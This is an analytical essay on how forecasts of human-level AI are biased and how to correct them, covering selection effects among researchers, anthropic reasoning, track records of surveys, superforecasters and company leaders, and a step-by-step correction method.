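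Over those nine months, 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Some of these moves probably reflect people answering a hard question slightly differently each time, and they mostly cancel out. The average still moved in the direction expected after a period of fast progress. However, the question was about AI's impact rather than its arrival date, and the second round closed in May 2026, before that autumn's mathematical results.

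For arrival dates, the nearest comparison is with a tournament the institute held in 2022. Its superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for advanced AI, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). In 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave 2047 for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century. The definitions differ, and the 2047 figure leaves out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100, so the real change was probably smaller than thirteen years. Even so, the wait that superforecasters expect appears to have shortened by considerably more than the four years that had passed.

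Published AI researchers' forecasts moved in the same direction between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has "sooner than we thought" in its subtitle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds the same shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and treats their agreement as strengthening the evidence. The agreement probably strengthens it less than three independent measurements would, because the people behind all three follow the same news and read one another's forecasts.

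Forecasters also seem to have reacted too little to the results of autumn 2026. Häggström (2026) recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that on October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. Six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis still came as "a huge surprise". The 2035 forecast that Eliezer Yudkowsky cited was only a week old by then. Forecasters may have moved that date a long way in October, but not far enough.

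### Whether growth sets the horizon

Both the position argument and a power law with a fixed α imply that slower-growing fields should have longer horizons.

People have made dated forecasts about nuclear fusion, quantum computing and cultured meat, so these fields could be useful comparisons. But nobody seems to have matched those forecasts with how fast each field was growing at the time, and the data are too thin to say whether slower growth goes with longer horizons. Alexander repeats the old joke that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. A constant thirty-year horizon would fit a field that doubled every thirty years under the position argument, or every seven and a half years under a power law with an α of 0.25, but the joke isn't evidence that fusion researchers' horizons really stayed constant.

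Three fields would be too few anyway, because separating the effect of growth from that of difficulty would probably take dozens. Under the power law, horizons also depend on α, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 1. A field that grew twice as fast as another could still have a horizon three times as long if its problem seemed much harder.

AI research offers a better test because its median horizon fell suddenly, from 38 years in the 2022 survey of published researchers to 24 in the 2023 survey. For growth to explain this with a fixed α, the field's growth rate would have had to rise by about 58% between the surveys, and researchers would have had to notice the rise. A constant growth rate closely fits a decade of AI publications, so such a large jump is unlikely. The position argument also implies the wrong horizon length, because AI research doubles in far less than 24 years.

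### The gap between specialists and superforecasters

If optimists enter a field and sceptics stay out, insiders and outsiders should still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. The 2022 tournament seems to support this. Specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

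The groups also disagreed about AGI, although the discussion was about catastrophes. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, and the experts gave 9%.

By 2026 most of the gap between experts and superforecasters had closed. On the question about AI's impact by 2040, the average difference between them shrank from 0.36 of a level to 0.17 in nine months. The superforecasters' median year for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. Superforecasters had hardly changed their views after four months of argument in 2022, but apparently did after seeing several years of results. We would expect this if the experts had been responding to evidence that superforecasters took longer to accept.

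The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 panel includes economists and policy experts, who may be less optimistic than the tournament's AI specialists. Superforecasters are also a different group from the people who never entered the field, such as students who thought AI was hopeless and chose another subject. Selection could therefore still bias the field's forecasts, even though superforecasters now agree with them.

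### Failed forecasts of human-level AI

Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast of it can be shown to be too early but not too late. The record will therefore make insiders look too optimistic, even if many of them were too pessimistic.

Even so, the early public forecasts were wrong by a wide margin. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, which is already off by at least 32 years. His less famous contemporaries did better. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, the 42% who said it would take more than fifty years were right. The median forecast of about 2022 has also passed, but four years is a small error after half a century.

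Few recent forecasts of human-level AI have reached their target dates. One that has is Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as a miss. Most other checkable forecasts concern milestones short of human-level AI.

### From balanced errors to late forecasts

When Alexander graded the 2016 survey in 2023, he found that researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. Their median date for AI writing a high-school history essay, 2023, was exactly right.

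Forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. Researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had already reached some of those milestones when they answered. The order in which they expected AI to master the tasks correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order.

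Alexander suggests that researchers gave similar answers in 2016 and 2022 because they sounded reasonable: about three years for easy things, five to ten for medium ones and fifty for hard ones. In 2016 the medium ones were five to ten years away, so the forecasts looked excellent. By 2022 they were months away or already done. His explanation fits the typical milestone, but not the large revision for mathematical theorems.

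The balanced score for 2016 has since become less balanced, because it left out dates that were still far in the future. If OpenAI's October 2026 results count as theorems worthy of top journals, the 2016 forecast for that milestone was about forty years too late. The largest errors look like this:

| Year of forecast | Milestone | Median wait forecast | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Theorems worthy of top journals | 50 years | about 10 years at most |
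| 2022 | Theorems worthy of top journals | 15 years | about 4 years at most |
| 2022 | Five milestones met by ChatGPT | 4 to 10 years | about 3 months |
| 2024 | A problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | about 30 years | under 2 years |

These rows are not typical, because AI has exceeded expectations most in mathematics and language. Several of the milestones overdue in 2023 involved games or physical skills. In 2016, for example, researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. An average over all milestones therefore hides that researchers were too optimistic about some kinds of work and far too pessimistic about others.

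### AI experts against superforecasters

The 2022 tournament allows a direct comparison of insiders and outsiders. It had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions have been settled by events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
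|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. The evidence is much weaker because the same general progress in language models raised all the scores. Still, it suggests that the experts knew something useful, and it is some evidence against the idea that optimists had made the field's short-term forecasts too early.

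Across all the settled questions, which also covered weapons, energy and climate technology, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat that rule.

The participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts' forecasts were less accurate than superforecasters' on both questions. Experts expected faster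 progress than superforecasters in climate technology as well as in AI, so general optimism about technology may explain part of their advantage on the AI questions.

### Enthusiasts and the expert panel

At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress over the coming year in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, so they were far more optimistic than most AI researchers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year:

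| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, but the last one is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. About two thirds of participants answered after the announcement, according to figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They still had to predict how much further the score would rise, and their predictions were good.

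The same enthusiasts expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how worried the public would be, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

The institute's broader panel did worse on benchmarks. Todd, who took part, forecast in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026, and most other participants gave lower figures. The score reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

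Even forecasts made in 2026 went out of date quickly. In the spring round, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About 85% of the increase that experts expected over eight months had occurred in less than three weeks.

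In mathematics, Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. At a constant hazard rate, that is about 6% a year. OpenAI's solution came within a year. An event with a 6% chance doesn't refute the forecast, but it fits a pattern in which most of the panel's surprises were in the same direction. Todd had been more pessimistic than the panel on this question, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

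Todd gives two reasons why he underestimated AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, but many of his forecasts assumed a rate between the old one and the new one. He also misread low scores. On a typical benchmark, going from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who counts percentage points will greatly underestimate the next gain. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and found that his forecasts improved, which suggests that some of his errors came from avoidable flaws in his method.

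### Company leaders and AI 2027

Leaders of AI companies have mostly erred in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger lists five well-known forecasts that had come due by September 2026. Only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures include Musk's forecast, a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

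The one-in-five success rate may make the forecasters look less accurate than they are, because the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, and bold forecasts are more likely to fail. Forecasts with short deadlines also come due first, so the early results contain too many of them. And the score treats a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd looked at how late the leaders were and judged them more favorably. He estimated that things they said would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

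The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, has a similar record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the quantities they had forecast was about 65% as fast as predicted, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast.

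The forecasters graded their own work, and the result depends on how very different quantities are averaged. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. Todd gives a range of 70 to 90%, but takes it from the same group's later update, so it isn't an independent check. This error is small compared with those in the researcher surveys, where the forecast wait was often four or more times too long.

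According to Todd, superforecasters predicted the slowest progress over the 18 months to October 2026, followed by experts, while company leaders predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. This ranking partly reflects the period. People who always expect fast progress will score best when progress is unusually fast, whether or not they have better information, and would have scored worst during the AI winter.

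### Milestones and the goal

Insiders' errors have changed direction. In the 1950s, 1960s and early 1970s, the best-known researchers predicted human-level AI decades too early. In 2016, published researchers' forecasts for the milestones that came due soonest were too early about as often as too late, but their forecasts for mathematics were far too late. From 2022 to 2026, researchers and expert panels mostly predicted milestones too late, while company leaders' predictions were somewhat too early. A fixed tendency towards optimism can't explain this record alone, but optimism combined with an unexpected change in the speed of progress could.

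If the milestones that researchers misjudged are good measures of the distance left to human-level AI, their dates for it may be too late as well. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. Someone who thinks that most human work is hard to test could accept the proof and keep a much later date. Todd notes that, as he and most other forecasters had expected, AI had not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, even though it had advanced faster than they thought it would.

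Forecasters' accuracy on milestones does not yet show who is right about the longer term. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast faster benchmark progress than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views about long-term risks. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including the one about whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists.

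## How to correct a forecast

Suppose an AGI researcher says in late 2026 that human-level AI has a 50% chance of existing by 2046, a horizon of twenty years. A reader could correct this for the researcher's place in a growing field, for the optimism of people who choose to work on AGI, or for growth that is faster than the researcher assumed. Some of these corrections make the date later and others make it earlier. They also overlap, so it is easy to correct for the same thing twice. One way to avoid that is to take five steps:

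1. Find out whether the forecast rests on a model, a trend or intuition.
2. Choose one anthropic rule and apply it at most once.
3. Use the gap between insiders and informed outsiders to limit the correction for selection, and put part of the gap down to expertise.
4. Restate the forecast as an amount of research effort, then convert it back into years at the current growth rate.
5. Compare the result with forecasts from better samples, and with questions that events will soon settle.

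### Models, trends and intuition

AI Impacts points out that optimism among people who enter a field biases their forecasts only to the extent that those forecasts rest on personal judgement. A procedure that others can check should give about the same date whoever carries it out.

In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov's level in 1997. An optimist and a sceptic would have drawn much the same line. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes this forecast and notes that human-level AI has no comparable measure. Anyone who extends a trend towards human-level AI has to judge which point on the trend counts as reaching it, and selection can affect that judgement.

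Judgement can also enter a model through its inputs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then worked out when developers could afford it. Her model, Bio Anchors, gave dates centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the main error was in her estimate of how fast better methods reduce the computation needed. Cotra assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, adjusted its result by judgement, and acknowledged that she had spent less time on this input than on the others.

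This step therefore requires knowing which input affects the date most and where its value came from. It fails if the forecaster chose the inputs to fit a date they already had in mind, because the finished model looks the same either way.

The researcher in the example bases the forecast only on a sense of how much work remains and an assumption that total research effort will keep doubling every ten years, without using a model. Selection could greatly affect a forecast like this.

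### One anthropic rule, used once

If a researcher's median forecast is 20 years, it stays at 20 under the self-indication assumption (SIA), because the researcher's place in the field's history is no reason to change it. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the researcher adds the field's growth rate to the hazard rate. If the field doubles in size every ten years, the median falls to 6.7 years.

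The SSA adjustment is right only if the forecast doesn't already include it. With a constant hazard rate, a 20-year forecast in this field can't include the full adjustment. An eight-year forecast could, so the reader would have to ask how the forecaster arrived at it.

No evidence about AI can show which rule is correct. A reader can at least use the same rule for every forecast, instead of SSA for the people who seem too cautious and SIA for the rest. The example continues with SIA, because someone making a forecast in 2026 already takes the date into account.

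### The gap between insiders and outsiders

In public statements since 2000, AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. If x is the share of this gap that comes from expertise, the corrected horizon is

20 + 18(1 − x) years.

The result is 20 years if the whole gap is expertise, 29 if half of it is, and 38 if none of it is.

Even 38 years is probably too high, because part of the gap comes from the pessimism of people who stayed out of AGI research. If the entrants' optimism accounts for about 70% of the gap, as in the earlier model of the keenest fifth, the upper end falls to about 33 years.

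One can estimate x by comparing the two groups' past accuracy. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did equally well overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That is a reason to weight both groups equally, which gives an estimate of 29 years. However, the experts did better on the AI questions, so a figure closer to 20 might be fairer.

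Averaging insiders' and outsiders' forecasts is called pooling. The simple average of 20 and 38 years is 29 years. The geometric mean, the square root of 20 × 38, is 27.6 years. It suits horizons better because people tend to disagree about them by a factor rather than by a number of years.

The choice of outsiders matters more than the type of average. The 18-year gap comes from 29 people, most of whom made their statements long before current AI systems existed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the outsiders were superforecasters, and they gave a slightly earlier date than the experts, so that gap is no reason to move an insider's date later. Neither comparison would show a bias that insiders and outsiders share, and outsiders who know enough about AI to be useful have usually taken an interest in it too.

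### Reweighting and selection models

Statisticians have more formal ways to correct for selection, but these work only on groups of forecasts. The simplest is reweighting, which gives more weight to each answer from the kinds of people who are underrepresented in a survey.

Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers of the economists in their study. North Americans made up 35% of the economists who took part but 55% of the list they came from, while Europeans made up 60% of those who took part and 41% of the list. To correct for continent alone, each North American's answer would count about 1.6 times (55/35) and each European's about 0.7 times (41/60). Karger and colleagues also weighted by years of experience. The weights made the forecasts of economic growth somewhat more conservative and those of employment more extreme, but the changes were well within the uncertainty. The groups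 from AI companies and policy organisations were too small to reweight.

Reweighting corrects only for measured characteristics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey of AI researchers, compared 406 people who responded with 399 who didn't, but could not rule out bias from unmeasured characteristics. The most important of these here is what people believed about AI before the survey.

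The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s that tries to correct for unmeasured characteristics. It estimates who enters a group and what the members say at the same time. Applied to AI forecasts, it would assume that

entrants' average log horizon = μ − k·m

where μ is the average for everyone who could have entered, m is how much keener than average the entrants are, in standard deviations, and k is how strongly keenness goes with expecting AI soon. On a bell curve, m depends only on the share of people who enter. It is 1.40 if a fifth enter and 0.97 if two fifths do.

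Estimating k requires something that changes how many people enter the field without changing what they believe. Suppose a government picks towns by lottery and offers AI scholarships there. In those towns, 40% of eligible students enter the field, and the entrants' median horizon is 31 years. In the other towns, 20% enter, and their median is 25 years. The lottery should have made the students in the two groups of towns alike, so the difference in medians must come from how selective entry was. The logarithm of 31/25 is 0.215. Dividing that by the difference in m, 0.43, gives a k of 0.5. Since m is 1.4 when 20% enter, the median for all the students, including those who never entered, is 25·e^(0.5 × 1.4), or about 50 years.

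Nobody seems to have collected data like this on AI forecasts. The method would also go wrong if students took the scholarships as a sign that the government expected AI soon, because the lottery itself would then have changed their beliefs. Without a lottery or something similar, the answer depends almost entirely on assuming a bell curve, so it would be better to report only the range of 20 to 38 years.

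### From years to effort and back

The researcher assumed that total effort doubles every ten years, so a forecast of 20 years means effort has to grow fourfold. If effort actually doubles every three years, roughly the recent rate for computer science papers on arXiv, a fourfold increase takes only six years.

That calculation assumes effort was already doubling every three years and the researcher hadn't noticed. If growth has only just sped up, the total takes longer to respond, because most of the past work was done at the slower pace. When the doubling time of yearly work drops from D₁ to D₂, the total grows by a factor F in

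D₂ · log₂(1 + (F − 1) · D₁/D₂) years.

With F = 4, D₁ = 10 and D₂ = 3, this is 10.4 years instead of six.

The result depends even more on how we measure effort. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and *Leading AI companies* give growth rates for AI chips and for the use of coding agents at OpenAI, and *Our latest work* covers Anthropic's spending on computation. Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

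| Measure of effort | Doubling time | Time to grow fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 8.2 years | 16 years |
| Computer science authors on arXiv | about 4 years | 8 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 9 months | 18 months |
| Anthropic's spending on computation | 6 months | 1 year |
| Computation used to train leading language models | 5 months | 10 months |
| Coding-agent use by OpenAI researchers | 1 month | 2 months |

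The conversion works only if the reader uses the measure the forecaster had in mind. Needing four times as much human research is different from needing four times as much computation. Davidson roughly estimates that one doubling of researcher-years is equivalent to 5.5 doublings of computation. A fourfold increase in research is two doublings, so it corresponds to 11 doublings of computation, which would take about five years at the growth rate for training and about eight at the rate for chips.

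John Crox tried this step on a real forecast in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025). Tom Davidson's 2023 model predicted AI capable of automating the whole economy by about 2040. Davidson assumed that effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) would grow about 2.5-fold a year, but Crox found that it was growing about twelvefold. When Crox put the new rate into the model, using conservative assumptions, the date moved to late 2034. Simple arithmetic would have moved it further, to 2029, because growth that took 17 years at the old rate would take a little over six at the new one.

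Crox also estimated how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. That estimate cut the computation needed for full automation about 5,000-fold and by itself moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Correcting only the growth rate would have made about half of the full correction.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* makes a related criticism of Cotra's model, arguing that the hard part is estimating how much computation AGI needs. Using a new growth rate doesn't change that estimate. If the researcher in the example is wrong about needing a fourfold increase, the six-year figure is wrong too.

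Growth may also slow. Crox thought computation for training could keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030, because each new generation of systems would by then cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The growth rate of effective compute may also depend on spending. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the idea that most of the apparent progress in methods came from a few methods that help far more at large scale. If so, slower growth in spending would also make methods appear to improve more slowly.

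A slowdown affects long forecasts most. The upper figure of 38 years corresponds to 3.8 doublings, which take 11.4 years at three years each. If the fast growth lasts only six years and the doubling time then returns to ten years, the same 3.8 doublings take 24 years.

### Adjusting for past errors

Another method corrects for the size of the bias without identifying its causes. A forecaster divides the actual wait by the predicted wait for each past forecast, then multiplies new predicted waits by the typical ratio.

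Correcting a forecast for past errors can lengthen or shorten it. The *AI 2027* forecasters found that progress was 65 to 75% as fast as they had predicted, so correcting their forecasts means multiplying the predicted times by about 1.3 to 1.5. A 20-year forecast would become 27 to 31 years. AI researchers' survey answers have instead tended to predict progress that was too slow, and 80,000 Hours describes them as historically too pessimistic about AI. If events typically took a quarter of the predicted time, a 20-year forecast would become five years.

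Soon after a forecast is made, grading only the events that have already happened makes the predicted waits look too long. A forecaster might predict a median wait of five years for each of ten events. If the forecaster is right and the hazard rates are constant, 13% of such events, or one or two of the ten, should still happen in the first year. A reader who graded only those events would conclude that the forecasts were at least five times too long. The remedy is to include the events that haven't happened yet, and compare how many of the ten were expected by the time of grading with how many occurred.

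The correction for past errors also overlaps with the other corrections. A group's record already includes the effect of selection, so a reader who has a long and relevant record for the group can use it instead of the gap between insiders and outsiders. If past forecasts were too late because the forecasters underestimated growth, then correcting for past errors and converting to current growth would correct the same mistake twice. Some forecasters have already fixed this mistake, as Todd did in 2025, so applying the old ratio to their new forecasts would overcorrect them.

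### Why the order matters

The table starts from 20 years and assumes that expertise explains half of the 18-year gap and selection explains the other half, so correcting for selection adds nine years. "Effort" means converting from a ten-year doubling time to a three-year one.

| Corrections, in order | Horizon in years |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Selection | 29 |
| Effort | 6 |
| Selection, effort | 8.7 |
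| Effort, selection | 15 |
| Selection, effort, SSA | 2.2 |
| Effort, SSA, selection | 11 |

The corrections for selection and effort move the forecast in opposite directions, and their order matters. Correcting for selection first gives 8.7 years, while correcting for effort first gives 15. The smaller figure is more consistent. If the people whose forecasts differed by nine years also expected effort to double every ten years, they disagreed about 0.9 doublings of work. That work takes 2.7 years at the faster rate of one doubling every three years. Adding the full nine years after the conversion would treat the same disagreement as three doublings, or an eightfold difference in the work required.

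The correction for selection should therefore come first, while the figures are still in the forecaster's own terms. Alternatively, it can be expressed as a factor, so that the order doesn't matter. Multiplying 20 by 1.45 (29/20) and by 0.3 gives 8.7 in either order.

Under SIA, the range of 20 to 38 years becomes 6 to 11 years after the conversion, or 10 to 16 if growth has only just sped up. But if the researcher already had a three-year doubling time in mind, 20 years didn't mean a fourfold increase, so the conversion should be left out and the range stays at 20 to 38 years. The researcher's unstated assumption about growth therefore changes the forecast more than the selection argument does, so it is worth asking about.

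### Questions that events will settle

It is better to start from a forecast that needs little correction. A panel that answers the same questions repeatedly, like the Forecasting Research Institute's, is a good source. The panel has to be large, because the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues matched were too few to show whether individuals changed their minds. But regular panel members may become less typical of their professions as they spend more time thinking about AI.

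Near-term questions help most when insiders and outsiders disagree about them. Suppose a reader gives even odds to the insiders' forecast of 20 years and the outsiders' forecast of 38. The insiders give some result a 60% chance of happening by 2028, and the outsiders give it 30%. If it happens, the odds become two to one in favour of the insiders, and the weighted average falls from 29 years to 26. If it doesn't, the odds become seven to four in favour of the outsiders, and the average rises to about 31.

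The panel has a suitable question about when AI will complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. But accuracy on such questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on longer-term ones. In the AI Digest's 2025 survey, which Epoch AI analysed, people with long timelines were about as accurate as people with short ones.

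That survey also shows why the sample matters. The AI Digest recruited most participants through its newsletter and X account. Of the 73% with some experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Their benchmark forecasts were useful because everyone could check them, but their median date for human-level AI describes the newsletter's readers better than it describes the field. A random sample from a list of published researchers avoids this problem, as long as the invitation doesn't reveal the topic and enough people reply.

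### Discounting people for their motives

Readers often correct forecasts by guessing at motives, for example that company leaders want investment or that academics want to seem respectable. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had repeatedly tried adjusting for people's motives instead of going by their statements and track records, and found it "easy to justify mentally, but also actively misleading".

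Correcting a forecast for the forecaster's motives is easy to justify whether the correction makes the date earlier or later, because there is a possible motive for bias in either direction. Astral Codex Ten lists the accusations that AI forecasters usually face, including that they choose distant dates so that nobody can check them, and early dates so that they can hope to live forever. One commenter used to think that the wish to live to see AGI made forecasts too early, but came to believe that the bias ran the other way.

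The argument over Cotra's model shows how hard such suspicions are to test. One commenter suggested that social pressure might have settled the date in advance, so that if Cotra had got the rate of progress right, she would have changed some other input to keep the same date. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that she had little freedom to adjust the rate because she had used the only suitable study available. The commenter answered that her later revision changed about five other things, which suggests that she had room to adjust the result, but neither of them could show what she would have done.

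A correction for selection doesn't require guessing what anyone wants, because it applies equally to everyone who entered the field in the same way. But readers can still abuse it by deciding how much of the gap is expertise based on whether they like the forecast. Someone who dislikes an early date, for example, can attribute none of the gap to expertise. The table above runs from 2.2 to 29 years, so a reader who chooses the corrections afterwards can get almost any answer.

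Readers can best guard against bias in their own corrections by choosing the method before they see the forecast. They write down which anthropic rule to use, which outsiders to compare with the researchers, how much of the gap between the two groups to attribute to expertise, and how to measure growth. The same rule then applies to welcome and unwelcome forecasts, and it should move sceptics' dates earlier if they stayed out of the field because they were sceptical. A reader who later finds a mistake can change the rule for the next forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends that governments decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

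A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one, and most people already know roughly what AI researchers predict, so they can guess whether a rule will move the forecast earlier or later. Testing the rule on old forecasts is a partial check. Adding nine years to insiders' dates would have improved Good's forecast of 1994 but worsened the 2016 survey's forecast that AI would prove theorems worthy of top journals by 2066.
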